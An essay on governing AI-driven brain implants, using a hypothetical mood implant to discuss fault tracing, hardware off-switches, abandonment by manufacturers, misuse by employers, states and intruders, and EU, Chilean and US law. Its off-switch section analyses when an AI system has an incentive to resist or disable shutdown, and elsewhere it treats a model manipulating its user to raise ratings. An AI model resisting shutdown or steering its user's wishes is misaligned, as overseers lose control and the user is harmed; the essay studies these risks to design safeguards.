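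They also concede that a user's best interest is hard to define without restricting her autonomy. A guardian that refuses too much would be useless or overbearing, so they suggest that it warn users rather than refuse, pause to explain if someone seems confused or pressured, and let users overrule it. These rules are sensible for sharing data but less reliable for stimulation, since the pulses themselves might lead the woman to overrule a warning. The list of changes she rejected before surgery would give the guardian a clearer standard than "best interest". If she overruled an objection based on that list, the guardian should alert her clinic so someone can discuss it with her.

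### The privacy cost

A full log would contain private information about the woman's mental states. Even a list of pulses would show when the implant classified her mood as low, and her calendar might show whom she was with at the time. Raw recordings are riskier because future decoders may extract information from them that nobody can extract today. A microphone at home would also record her husband and their guests.

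Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue against treating all neural data as equally sensitive, since a coarse scalp recording may reveal little. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes keeping raw signals on the implant or a nearby hub and sending only results, such as intended speech sounds or triggers for stimulation. This would protect privacy, but a reviewer who received only results couldn't check how the model interpreted the signals.

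One compromise is to log every pulse but save only a random 1% of each day's raw signals, or about 14 minutes. A constant fault would show up in the first day's sample. A fault that affected one minute a day would have about a 50% chance of appearing in a sample within 69 days. Deleting the samples after 90 days, unless an investigation was under way, would limit the information that a thief or a future decoder could extract from them.

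The manufacturer shouldn't hold the only copy of the log, because it exists to check the manufacturer's own product. Data practices at consumer neurotechnology companies add to the concern. Scientific American describes a 2024 Neurorights Foundation analysis of 30 such companies' data policies. Nearly all the companies had complete control over the data users provided, which lets most of them sell it. The other possible holders of the log each have drawbacks too.

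| Who holds the log | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Nobody else needs to see it. | She may not be able to interpret it, and the implant may affect whether she keeps it. |
| Her clinician | The clinician can connect it with her symptoms and act quickly. | The clinician chose the treatment and may depend on the manufacturer for support. |
| A trustee who must act for patients | The trustee has no stake in the treatment and can set conditions for the company's access. | Someone has to pay for it, and a store of many patients' records is a tempting target. |
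| A regulator | It can compare thousands of patients and find faults that affect only a few. | The state would hold records of people's moods. |

A trustee is the best holder of the full log, provided the manufacturer doesn't control the trustee's funding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues and the MIT essay both support data trusts of this kind, mainly to keep companies from exploiting neural data. The clinician would need only summaries and alarms, and the regulator would need only fault reports with names removed, except during an investigation. The woman should be able to read the full log and see who else has read it. She should also be able to have it deleted, after a waiting period in which someone checks whether the implant could have influenced her request.

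Access should depend on why someone wants the data as well as who they are. When a US working group discussed brain foundation models in January 2026, its first topic was "contextual privacy", the idea that information can be appropriate in one setting and harmful in another (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting*, 2026). A week of low mood estimates could help the woman's doctor but count unfairly against her in a custody dispute.

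### Tracing a fault

Suppose the woman's implant reads her brain through four electrodes and usually delivers about 120 bursts of stimulation a day. On 9 March, one electrode fails. The model replaces the missing signal with a prediction based on her first weeks after surgery, when she was more depressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that filling in lost signals can turn into inventing data as sensors degrade. The model's estimates of her mood fall, so it stimulates more. She starts entering 7s instead of 6s and tells the clinic that she has never felt better.

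The clinic has set an alarm for any week in which the number of bursts rises by more than 25%. In the last week of March the average reaches 155 a day, a rise of 29%. The clinic then works through the records:

1. Her doctor compares the pulse log with her ratings. More stimulation and a better mood could simply mean that the treatment is working. But the model estimates that her mood has worsened while she reports that it has improved, so at least one of them is wrong.
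2. The version number hasn't changed since January, so an update isn't the cause.
3. An engineer runs the saved signals through a copy of that version, and it orders the same bursts that appear in the log. The software is therefore working as its makers built it, and the fault must lie in its design or in the signals it receives.
4. The second reader, which doesn't fill in missing signals, agrees with the implant until 9 March and then gives higher estimates of her mood. The saved samples show that one channel went flat that day, and a test at the clinic confirms that the electrode has failed.

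A guardian model that received the same filled-in signal would probably have approved every burst.

The clinic now knows why the implant stimulated her more, but not what the extra stimulation did to her. With their consent, the clinic had recorded the woman and her husband talking in February and again in April. A reviewer without an implant watches both recordings without knowing their dates. In each, the husband mentions that he isn't sleeping. In February she asks him why, and in April she changes the subject.

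Two conversations are weak evidence, because she may just have been tired in April. The clinic therefore arranges a blinded comparison of the old and new stimulation rates, and limits the implant to 120 bursts a day until it has the result.

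## Keeping the power to stop the system, undo its effects and have it removed

The clinic could cap the woman's implant at 120 bursts a day because the designers had given the clinic a control that the model could not override. Stopping the implant requires a similar control. But a clinic that can stop an implant may still have no way to reverse its effects or replace the relief it gave. Before surgery, the clinic should plan how to do all three.

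### Stopping, reversing and living without the implant

An off button in an app sends a request to the implant's software. The current may continue if the software has crashed or if the AI model handles the request. A safer control cuts the circuit between the battery and the electrodes, for example with a switch that opens when someone holds a magnet over the implant. The clinic should test this control at every visit by measuring the current at the electrodes.

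Output limits protect the patient when nobody is there to stop the device. They should cap the amount of stimulation per day as well as the strength of each pulse. Scangos's team allowed their patient's device at most 300 six-second bursts a day. Without such a cap, a device could deliver 14,400 bursts a day, back to back, without exceeding the permitted strength. The outermost limits should be in hardware, because an update can rewrite any limit that exists only in software. The clinic can set and adjust tighter limits within them.

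When a part fails, the system should switch to a state chosen in advance. Turning off is not always safest, since a man whose stimulator lets him walk could fall if it cut out on the stairs. A robotic arm holding hot tea should stop moving without letting go, and a headset can show the plain camera picture. For the mood implant, a reasonable choice is the last fixed pattern of pulses the clinic tested, with learning disabled and the off control still working.

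Reversing the implant's effects starts with its software. The manufacturer should keep every earlier version, including what the model had learned by then, in a form that runs without the company's servers. An old version may work poorly with the woman's current brain signals, so an engineer should test it on recent recordings first. Restoring an earlier version doesn't always help. When her electrode failed in March, the software had not changed since January, so the earlier version would have made the same mistake. The clinic would instead need to exclude the signals and ratings recorded since the failure from any future training.

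Reinstalling the old software doesn't restore the patient's earlier perceptions or wishes, and trained changes to perception can last for months. If the pulses had changed how the woman reads faces, her clinic could wait for the change to fade or try to train her perception back. Retraining would be a new intervention that carries its own risks and requires separate consent.

She also needs a plan for living without the implant. It should set out whether to reduce the current in steps, which treatment will replace it, and who will check on her in the first weeks. Raymaekers's team had to shorten the period without current for two of five patients, so the plan should allow for her depression returning quickly. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, lists three possible outcomes after a trial: the device stays in place but inactive,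 it keeps running with follow-up care, or surgeons remove it. Leaving it in place avoids an operation, but Hansson (2021) points out in *The ethics of explantation* that some implants make MRI scans risky, which is a reason to remove an inactive one.

### The off-switch game

A physical switch works whatever the model has learned. Researchers have also asked whether a system's goal could give it an incentive to leave the switch alone. Most goals give it an incentive to disable the switch, because a system that is off can't achieve them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

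Let U be the value of the action to her, and let being switched off be worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from deferring to her is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot believes U might be. The second term is the value of the robot's better alternative, acting at once or switching itself off.

Suppose the implant's model proposes a new pattern of pulses, which is worth 10 to the woman with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Using it at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If she judges correctly, she allows the pattern when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 3.2 is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never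 worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

But people make mistakes. If she errs at a rate e in both directions, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e, which exceeds 2.8 only when e is below about 0.35.

| How the woman judges | Value of deferring to her | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 | 2.8 |
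| Wrongly 20% of the time | 4.16 | 2.8 |
| Wrongly 50% of the time | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Approves everything | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the last row, the pulses have made her approve whatever the model proposes, so her oversight adds nothing. The model would also gain nothing by disabling the switch, so a working switch that she never presses is no evidence that anyone is overseeing the implant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This assumption fits ordinary slips, but a device that had lowered its user's standards could make her approve very harmful patterns too.

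The incentive to defer also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the model were certain that a pattern was worth 10, deferring would be worth 10(1 − e), so any error rate above zero would favour bypassing her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem in a robot that is too certain of what a person wants and knows her to be irrational, and so has less incentive to let her switch it off. Resisting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch. But a model that had learned that depressed patients often refuse helpful treatment might treat the woman's attempt to switch it off as it would the toddler's.

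Designers can't solve this by making the model as uncertain as possible, because it would be bad at choosing what to do. This problem gets worse as the number of available actions grows, and an implant can choose between many patterns. The analysis also covers only a single decision in which the person's choice is the only source of information. With another source, such as neural signals, a robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

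If she repeatedly switches the implant off, the model may learn to avoid whichever pulses usually precede the interruptions, even if those pulses were good for her. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods can learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided that the interruptions are not too frequent.

The example implant does not meet a more basic assumption of the game, because its model maximises the user's ratings rather than what is good for her. The game is a reason to make such models uncertain about what is good for their users, but her safety should not depend on it.

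### Who may press the switch

The woman should be able to stop the stimulation at any time without giving a reason. A faulty stimulation pattern could conceivably make her want to stop, but a pause is usually easy to reverse. The decision is harder when she wants to continue and her clinic suspects that the implant produced that wish.

One answer is an advance instruction. Before surgery, she could write that the clinic should switch the implant off for four weeks if tests show that it has weakened her interest in teaching, even if she objects at the time. Bioethicists call this a Ulysses contract. *Consent in flux* objects that advance directives generally do not bind a competent patient who has changed her mind. It argues that a person is not less autonomous merely because her preferences changed after implantation.

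That argument is about people who agreed before surgery to give up an implant and, after living with it, want to keep it. The woman has also lived with her implant, but its pulses may have shaped her judgement of that experience. A pause partly separates the experience from the pulses' influence, because she still remembers life with the implant while the current is off. Her instruction should therefore authorise a pause and a new decision, but not removal. Even a pause overrides a competent adult for four weeks, and her depression may return and influence her decision.

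She could instead name a second person who may stop the implant. Her husband is the obvious choice, but he could misjudge a change that is good for her, and few people would accept a spouse having such control over their mood. He should only be able to return the implant to its safe state for a few days while the clinic investigates, never to increase the stimulation. If she wants to replace him, the change could take effect after a short delay, in case the implant has changed how she feels about him.

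Compulsory off periods apply to every patient, so nobody has to accuse a particular patient of having lost her judgement. But they interrupt the treatment of people who show no sign of harm, and for some patients they would be dangerous. A clinic could reduce the coercion by requiring off periods only while the implant's model is learning. A patient who refused one could then continue treatment with her implant on a fixed setting, but she would lose the learning model.

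*Consent in flux* proposes that clinics ask for consent again once the user can control the device reliably, when it has significantly changed her life, near the end of a trial or once a year in ordinary care, and whenever she says she wants to keep it or have it removed. If her wishes conflict with the plan, an ethics committee would review the case with advice from an independent consultant. The paper also proposes treating leaving a study and having the implant removed as separate decisions, so that someone could stop taking part in research and keep a device that helps her.

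Removal is harder to undo than a pause. Hansson explains that removing an implant ends a treatment, which a competent patient may always demand, but it is also surgery, which doctors should not perform if it would harm the patient. One woman he describes wanted her cochlear implant removed because she identified with Deaf culture. She turned down offers to deactivate it or remove only part of it, and the surgeons eventually took it out, although she could never have another implant. In another case, a man insisted on having his heart defibrillator removed, even though it had already saved his life twice. His heart stopped four months after the operation, and once doctors had revived him, he asked for a new defibrillator.

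If the woman asks for removal, her clinic should normally switch the implant off first, then operate if she still wants it out after a set period. Before implanting it, the clinic should tell her how long that period is and in what circumstances surgeons would refuse to remove it.

### When the support ends

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, did not want her implant removed. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* reports that she joined a trial of 15 people in 2010, when she was having about three seizures a month. The implant, made by NeuroVista, warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take a drug in time. She had no seizures during the two-year trial. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and the implant's battery would last only three years. Her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to buy the device, but she had to have it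 removed, and her seizures returned.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman whose brain implant protected her from seizures. She said the implant had made her more capable of acting, and she described lasting trauma after its removal. The researchers think the removal may have violated her rights. This is one person's account, and she lost her protection from seizures and a device she considered part of herself at the same time, so the interviews can't show how much each loss contributed to her distress.

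Leggett said she would have done anything to keep her implant, even though it only recorded brain activity and gave warnings, and did not stimulate her brain. So if the woman with the mood implant said the same, it would not show that the pulses had manipulated her.

*Non-voluntary BCI explantation* examines Leggett's rights under two theories of mind. If the mind can extend into devices, as Clark and Chalmers argued about Otto's notebook, removing Leggett's device took away part of her mind. If it can't, the removal took away something her brain relied on, and the practical harm could be just as great. Marcello Ienca told *MIT Technology Review* that if an interface can become part of a person's self, nobody should remove it without consent except for medical necessity. But even with a right to refuse surgery, Leggett would still have needed a replacement battery.

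Users of Second Sight's retinal implants lost the company's support while they still had the hardware. The company began phasing out its Argus II implant in 2019, when more than 350 people had received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. The company nearly collapsed and later planned a merger and a change of business. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that one user, Ross Doerr, said the company contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020.

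Barbara Campbell had used her eye implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she changed trains in the New York subway, according to an account from IEEE Spectrum's investigation reprinted by Science Friday. Stealth Optional's *Bionic Eye users left blind, looking for parts after company abandonment* reports that the implant stayed in her eye because surgery to remove it was too risky.

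Hansson describes an earlier case, the Dobelle project, which gave blind people electrodes on the visual cortex between about 1975 and 2005 and charged them up to $200,000 to take part. Some could find their way or detect objects with the implant, and felt a profound loss when it failed or the project ended.

### Rules and money for continued care

Patients can also lose support while the company is still in business. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, note that insurers may refuse to pay for an implant's maintenance after a trial because it is still experimental. In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of researchers named access and maintenance after a trial as a pressing ethical issue. Some recommended giving participants a conventional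 stimulator with a rechargeable battery when the study ends. For the woman, that would mean a fixed setting instead of a learning model, but it would be much better than an implant that no longer works.

Doctors have since tried to define abandonment. A group convened by the neurologist Michael Okun found that only 7 of the 734 articles it reviewed were relevant to the problem. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* gives the group's definition, which covers failing to provide the basic elements of consent, to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime, or to deal with immediate needs that could make the device unsafe or ineffective. In failed research trials, what counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. That exception may be fair to small research teams, but it leaves the definition unclear for trials,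 where patients have often lost support.

The bioethicist Joseph Fins proposes a stricter principle of non-abandonment, under which investigators must provide continuing care once a trial has implanted a device, and sponsors must pay for it. But in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer called the lack of continued access after first trials a grey area, because participants are told many times that they may not benefit and still agree to take part. That warning does not cover the possibility that an implant will work and then stop.

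Hansson quotes other critics, a group of clinicians and ethicists, who would not oblige researchers to pay for removing implants if this made the research unsustainable. He replies that a trial should not take place if researchers can't afford to let people leave. This is convincing for removal, since the right to leave means little to a participant who can't afford the surgery. But lifelong maintenance costs more, and requiring researchers to pay for it could prevent trials that would have helped people with no other treatment.

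Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary results from a representative survey in which 77% disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a beneficial device. They add that companies or researchers might be liable for negligence if they had a duty to maintain it. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* found that one Dutch ethics committee wanted a brain-computer interface trial to offer continued access at no cost, according to the patient's wishes. Payment rules, however, can favor removal. *Consent in flux* reports that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a reimbursable price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive interface but has no matching arrangement for keeping one.

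Hansson proposes that an implant that does the work of an organ should count as part of the patient's body until surgeons remove it, which would give the patient an inalienable right to it. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights over the device and its AI once they have become part of someone's body. The patient's right could stop a company from reclaiming an implant, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to repair it.

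Fins's principle also fails if the sponsor goes bankrupt, so companies should set money aside before the first operation. If maintaining an implant costs $5,000 a year for 20 years, a company with 50 patients would have to reserve $5 million. If only one company in five failed, a shared fund would need about $1 million from each company of that size, because the surviving companies would maintain their own patients' devices. The fund could still run out if several companies failed in the same year.

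With money alone, Doerr still could not have found out what was happening to his implant or had another company service it. Doctors could not always trace the women affected by the 2010 scandal over faulty PIP breast implants, and several countries then set up patient registers. Brain implants need similar registers. An independent trustee should also hold the software, repair instructions and access keys, and release them to a clinic if the manufacturer stops supporting the device.

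## Finding out who else can direct the system, and what law binds them

Whoever holds the software and access keys for the woman's implant can change what it does to her. Her model might alter her by accident while optimising for higher ratings, but a person or organisation could do so on purpose. The most likely to do so are the manufacturer, an employer, a government or a criminal. They have different aims, and some need much less access than others.

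### The maker

The manufacturer writes the updates and often stores the recordings, so it already has all the access it would need to make money from the data, or from adjusting the device so that users stay longer and buy more.

There is good evidence that companies want the data. Moens reports in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens’ minds* that more than half of the consumer companies reviewed by the Neurorights Foundation explicitly allowed themselves to share user data with third parties. But a privacy policy doesn't show whether a company has actually shared data.

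Companies may also do more with neural data than users agreed to. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) gives the example of earbuds that record brain signals. Someone who lets the earbuds collect signals has not necessarily agreed to let the company infer how attentive she is, let alone to let another company conclude that she is unsuitable for a job.

Nobody has documented a company adjusting a neural device's stimulation for profit, but an OECD recommendation from 2019 listed "the vulnerability of cognitive patterns for commercial or political manipulation" among its concerns. The opportunity is growing as stimulation moves out of the clinic. Hethcoat (2026) notes in *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* that in December 2025 the FDA approved the first prescription device that people with depression can use at home to stimulate their own brains.

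### The employer

An employer could use neural data to make staff safer and more attentive, or to learn who is bored and thinking of leaving. Both uses require only read access, which a headband can provide.

Employers already monitor fatigue this way. SmartCap sells an EEG band that fits inside a hard hat and warns miners and lorry drivers when they are getting drowsy. Monitoring emotions is more doubtful. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese companies were using sensors in workers' caps to detect emotions, and that one power company credited the system with a large rise in profits. No independent test supported that claim, and a few electrodes on the scalp detect drowsiness far more easily than anger or anxiety. It is conjecture that employers will stimulate their workers' brains.

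A worker who could lose her job is hardly free to refuse a headband. The Australian Human Rights Commission therefore recommends banning neurotechnology at work except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries, according to Disability Insider. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a narrower ban, on AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, so SmartCap's warnings would remain legal.

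### The state

A government could want evidence against a suspect, a prediction of who will reoffend, or control over prisoners. It could put a brain-recording cap on a suspect during an interrogation, or order a manufacturer to hand over existing recordings.

Police in India have used the first method for two decades. In the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) test, a suspect wearing an EEG cap hears statements about the crime, and software looks for brain activity that supposedly shows she remembers taking part. Moens reports that police have used BEOS in hundreds of serious cases despite little scientific support, and that a committee appointed by the Indian government called it "sub-optimal" in 2008. That year, a court in Pune convicted a woman of murder partly because of her BEOS result. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that police may not force anyone to take such tests,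 and the results themselves are inadmissible.

Al Bayan's *التقنيات العصبية".. هل تصبح أفكار الإنسان عارية؟* points out that a suspect might recognise a crime scene from the news, or show fear because of the interrogation. But even if no one learns to read minds, an inaccurate test can still be useful to the police and cause harm, because a suspect who believes it works may confess.

In October 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a report on neurotechnology in justice systems. It warns that recordings from a gaming or wellness headset could be used as evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). The report calls for scientific validation, bans on coercive and abusive uses, and explicit consent in criminal justice. Requiring scientific validation would rule out Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) profiling.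 Requiring consent offers weaker protection, because a suspect in custody may fear that refusing will look like guilt.

The use of neurotechnology to alter prisoners' minds is still mostly conjecture. In *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, Andrew (2025) considers its potential uses in detention, interrogation and correctional systems. The closest real precedent is Heath's attempt to change the sexuality of patient B-19, who was in police custody.

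### Could interfaces make a dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make permanent, worldwide totalitarian rule more likely. The argument has four steps:

1. Dictatorships are vulnerable to citizens and officials who hide their dissent. An interface that reads attitudes would expose them.
2. An interface that stimulates the brain could punish dissenting thoughts or replace them with loyalty, so nobody would want to rebel.
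3. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, so such a state would be safe from outside as well.
4. Democracies would still collapse now and then, but these dictatorships never would. Free countries would disappear one by one, without any country having to conquer the rest.

The last step is about probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given year and *q* the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free is

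q / (p + q)

If a free country has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has the same chance of becoming free, half of all countries will be free in the long run. If interfaces cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming free to 0.05%, that share falls to 9%. It reaches zero only if the chance is exactly zero, and even then about 61% of the countries that are free today would still be free after a century. These numbers are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends on dictatorships lasting forever.

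That is one of the weakest premises, because somebody has to run the system. If the officials who adjust everyone else's loyalty have no implants, they can stage a coup. If they do have implants, someone else must control those implants, and the same problem arises for that person. A ruler's death could also start a fight over who controls the system.

Rafferty also assumes that everyone will have an implant. In this scenario, consumers adopt the devices first, and governments could then requisition the data. So far Neuralink has implanted a few dozen people, all of them in medical trials. To force surgery on a whole population, a regime would already need most of the control that the implants are meant to provide.

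The technical premises are no stronger. Rafferty cites a survey in which 86% of researchers expected neural interfaces to reach the market, but an implant that only moves a cursor would satisfy that prediction. Decoders have produced mostly gibberish from free thought, even with cooperative volunteers. Brain stimulation has caused urges, mania and infatuation, but no experiment has made anyone loyal to a chosen leader.

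Rafferty is pessimistic about most remedies. Governments often drop legal protections in a crisis, and export controls would be hard to enforce because the devices, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare material. Promoting non-surgical devices that only read brain activity might reduce the demand for implants or increase it. Rafferty also suggests that cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses could free people by disabling their implants, but this would endanger anyone who needs stimulation to walk.

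The argument is a reason to keep governments from gaining routine access to medical implants, since that access would be hard to take back if the technology improved. It gives little reason to expect permanent dictatorship in the coming decades.

### Soldiers

Armed forces could use neural interfaces to control drones faster or keep troops alert for longer. They also have an unusual way to get access, which is to order soldiers to use the devices. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded six teams to develop interfaces that able-bodied troops could use without surgery. US Air Force researchers have tested whether a weak electric current through the scalp keeps tired people alert.

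Weapons that act on an enemy's brain are still conjecture. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry", but it published no evidence that such weapons existed. Small Wars Journal's *Neurotechnology and the Transformation of War's Human Domain* (2026) summarises a UN disarmament institute's report on the military opportunities and risks of tools that read or influence the brain.

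Consent is the more immediate problem. A soldier may fear that refusing a device will hurt her career, and one who accepts an implant will still have it when she leaves the army. The Australian commission's proposals on criminal justice and military use include a moratorium. The EU's AI Act does not help soldiers, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### The intruder

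A criminal could steal the woman's recordings to blackmail her, or threaten to switch off her treatment unless she pays. Tampering with the stimulation would require deeper access. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes hijacking as an "emerging possibility", and nobody has documented a criminal taking over a patient's brain implant.

Researchers have found security weaknesses in neural devices, however. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed that signals from a consumer EEG headset revealed information about private facts such as the wearer's bank, reducing uncertainty about them by 15% to 40%. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues reported that a commercial neurostimulator had an inadequately protected radio link. Pacemakers have had security flaws too. In 2017 about 465,000 of them in the United States needed a software update to fix one, although nobody was known to have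 exploited it.

| Part of the system | Known class of weakness | What it could mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link to the implant | No encryption, or no check on who is sending commands | Someone nearby could intercept her data or interfere with her settings. |
| Phone app and the clinic's programming device | Stolen passwords or an infected device | An intruder would have the same powers as she or her doctor. |
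| Company servers | One account or update system serves everyone | A single breach could affect every patient. |
| Bought-in software | Outdated components | The implant could inherit a flaw that its maker doesn't know about. |
| The learning model | Corrupted signals or training data | The implant could choose bad pulses with no break-in to the device itself. |

US law sets requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in 2023, a company that applies to sell such a device must:

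- give the FDA a plan for finding and handling security flaws after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- design and maintain the device and its related systems so that there is reasonable assurance of their security;
- provide regular updates, and faster ones for critical flaws;
- list the software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The section covers applications to sell a device but not to start a trial, and most people with brain-computer interfaces are in trials. It also can't make a bankrupt company issue updates. Stronger protection has drawbacks, since encryption uses battery power and an emergency doctor may need quick access to an unconscious patient's implant. The implant's hardware limits would still hold if an intruder got past every other protection.

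### What European law forbids

The AI Act comes closer than most laws to regulating influence itself. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
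3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, names machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make such manipulation easier. According to the recital, a company can break the ban without intending harm, so the ban could apply to a learning model that may manipulate its user although nobody planned it.

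Suppose the woman's on-off test showed that her pulses had weakened her interest in teaching. She cannot feel the pulses, so the technique might well count as subliminal, and the test would be evidence that she would have decided differently without them. But she is content at home, so a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. The same recital says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment given, for example, with the patient's explicit consent. The manufacturer would argue that she agreed to treatment for depression, and she would have to reply that her consent did not cover changes to her plans.

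The case would be easier if an update had made her keep buying an expensive subscription, because financial loss can count as harm and selling subscriptions isn't treatment. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. As adopted in 2024, the Act would treat the AI in an implant like hers as high-risk, but the duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The article covers the risk that people will trust a machine too readily, but it does not require overseers to be people whose judgement the machine cannot alter. The clinic would have to add that requirement itself.

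Her data has firmer protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mood estimates from a medical implant are health data, and a company that wants to use them beyond her treatment will usually need her explicit consent. She can demand a copy, ask for deletion and sue for compensation. The law is less clear about data from a wellness headband. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that members of a 20-person British citizens' jury were surprised to learn that brain data doesn't automatically get the UK's strongest data protection, though such a small jury is weak evidence of public opinion. The UK regulator plans to consult on guidance in early 2027.

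### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. It leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, soon tested it in court. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings on its servers. His free licence did not let him export them. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized data before using them for research. An appeal court rejected his claim.

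In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use his data for research, ordered the company to delete his recordings, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. The case shows that a user can enforce a right over his brain data. But a Chilean ruling binds only the parties to the case, and this one concerned a device that only reads brain activity. No court has yet ruled on whether the amendment protects someone whose device changed what he wants.

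Girardi also knew that Emotiv had his recordings. The procedure he used requires people to go to court within 30 days of the act or of learning about it. A person who never notices a change in herself can't start that procedure.

### American law

Ten US states have drafted laws that specifically cover neural data, and four have passed them, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. Colorado's took effect in August 2024, California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026.

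Their definitions leave gaps. Colorado's covers biological data, including neural data, only if someone uses or intends to use them for identification. The woman's implant estimates her mood and does not identify her, so its signals may fall outside that definition, although other rules on health data could still apply. California's law excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. If an app worked out her mood from her typing, the result would not count as neural data, even if it matched the implant's estimate.

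The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for laws based on how people use the data, which would also spare basic researchers unnecessary restrictions. Such laws would treat the app and the implant alike. But a law based on the data's source has the advantage of protecting recordings before anyone knows what future decoders will extract from them.

None of the four laws gives people a general right to sue a company for misusing their neural data. Enforcement is mostly up to state officials. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but it works case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

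Three senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules, but it would not itself restrict companies. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

The FDA regulates the implant itself and requires evidence that it is safe and effective for its stated purpose. If the purpose is to relieve depression, lower depression scores could satisfy that test even if the patient's other aims change. An implant like hers would need the FDA's most demanding form of approval, which can also make it harder for patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this form of approval bars state-law claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements.

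### International recommendations

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology of November 2025 covers much of what these laws leave out. It calls for special protection of neural data and any other data that reveal mental states, so the typing app's data would be covered too. According to Al Bayan, it also rules out manipulative or deceptive uses in politics, medicine and commerce. But *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025) notes that it is non-binding guidance. The woman cannot take anyone to court for ignoring it unless her country writes it into law.

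The OECD's October 2026 paper on neurodata draws on a study of 16 companies in six countries. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the companies distinguish physiological recordings from "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions. Most of them want more clarity about how medical-device, AI and privacy law fit together. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies can't represent the whole industry, but data protection authorities are unlikely to find out what a company infers from its recordings if they never hear from it.

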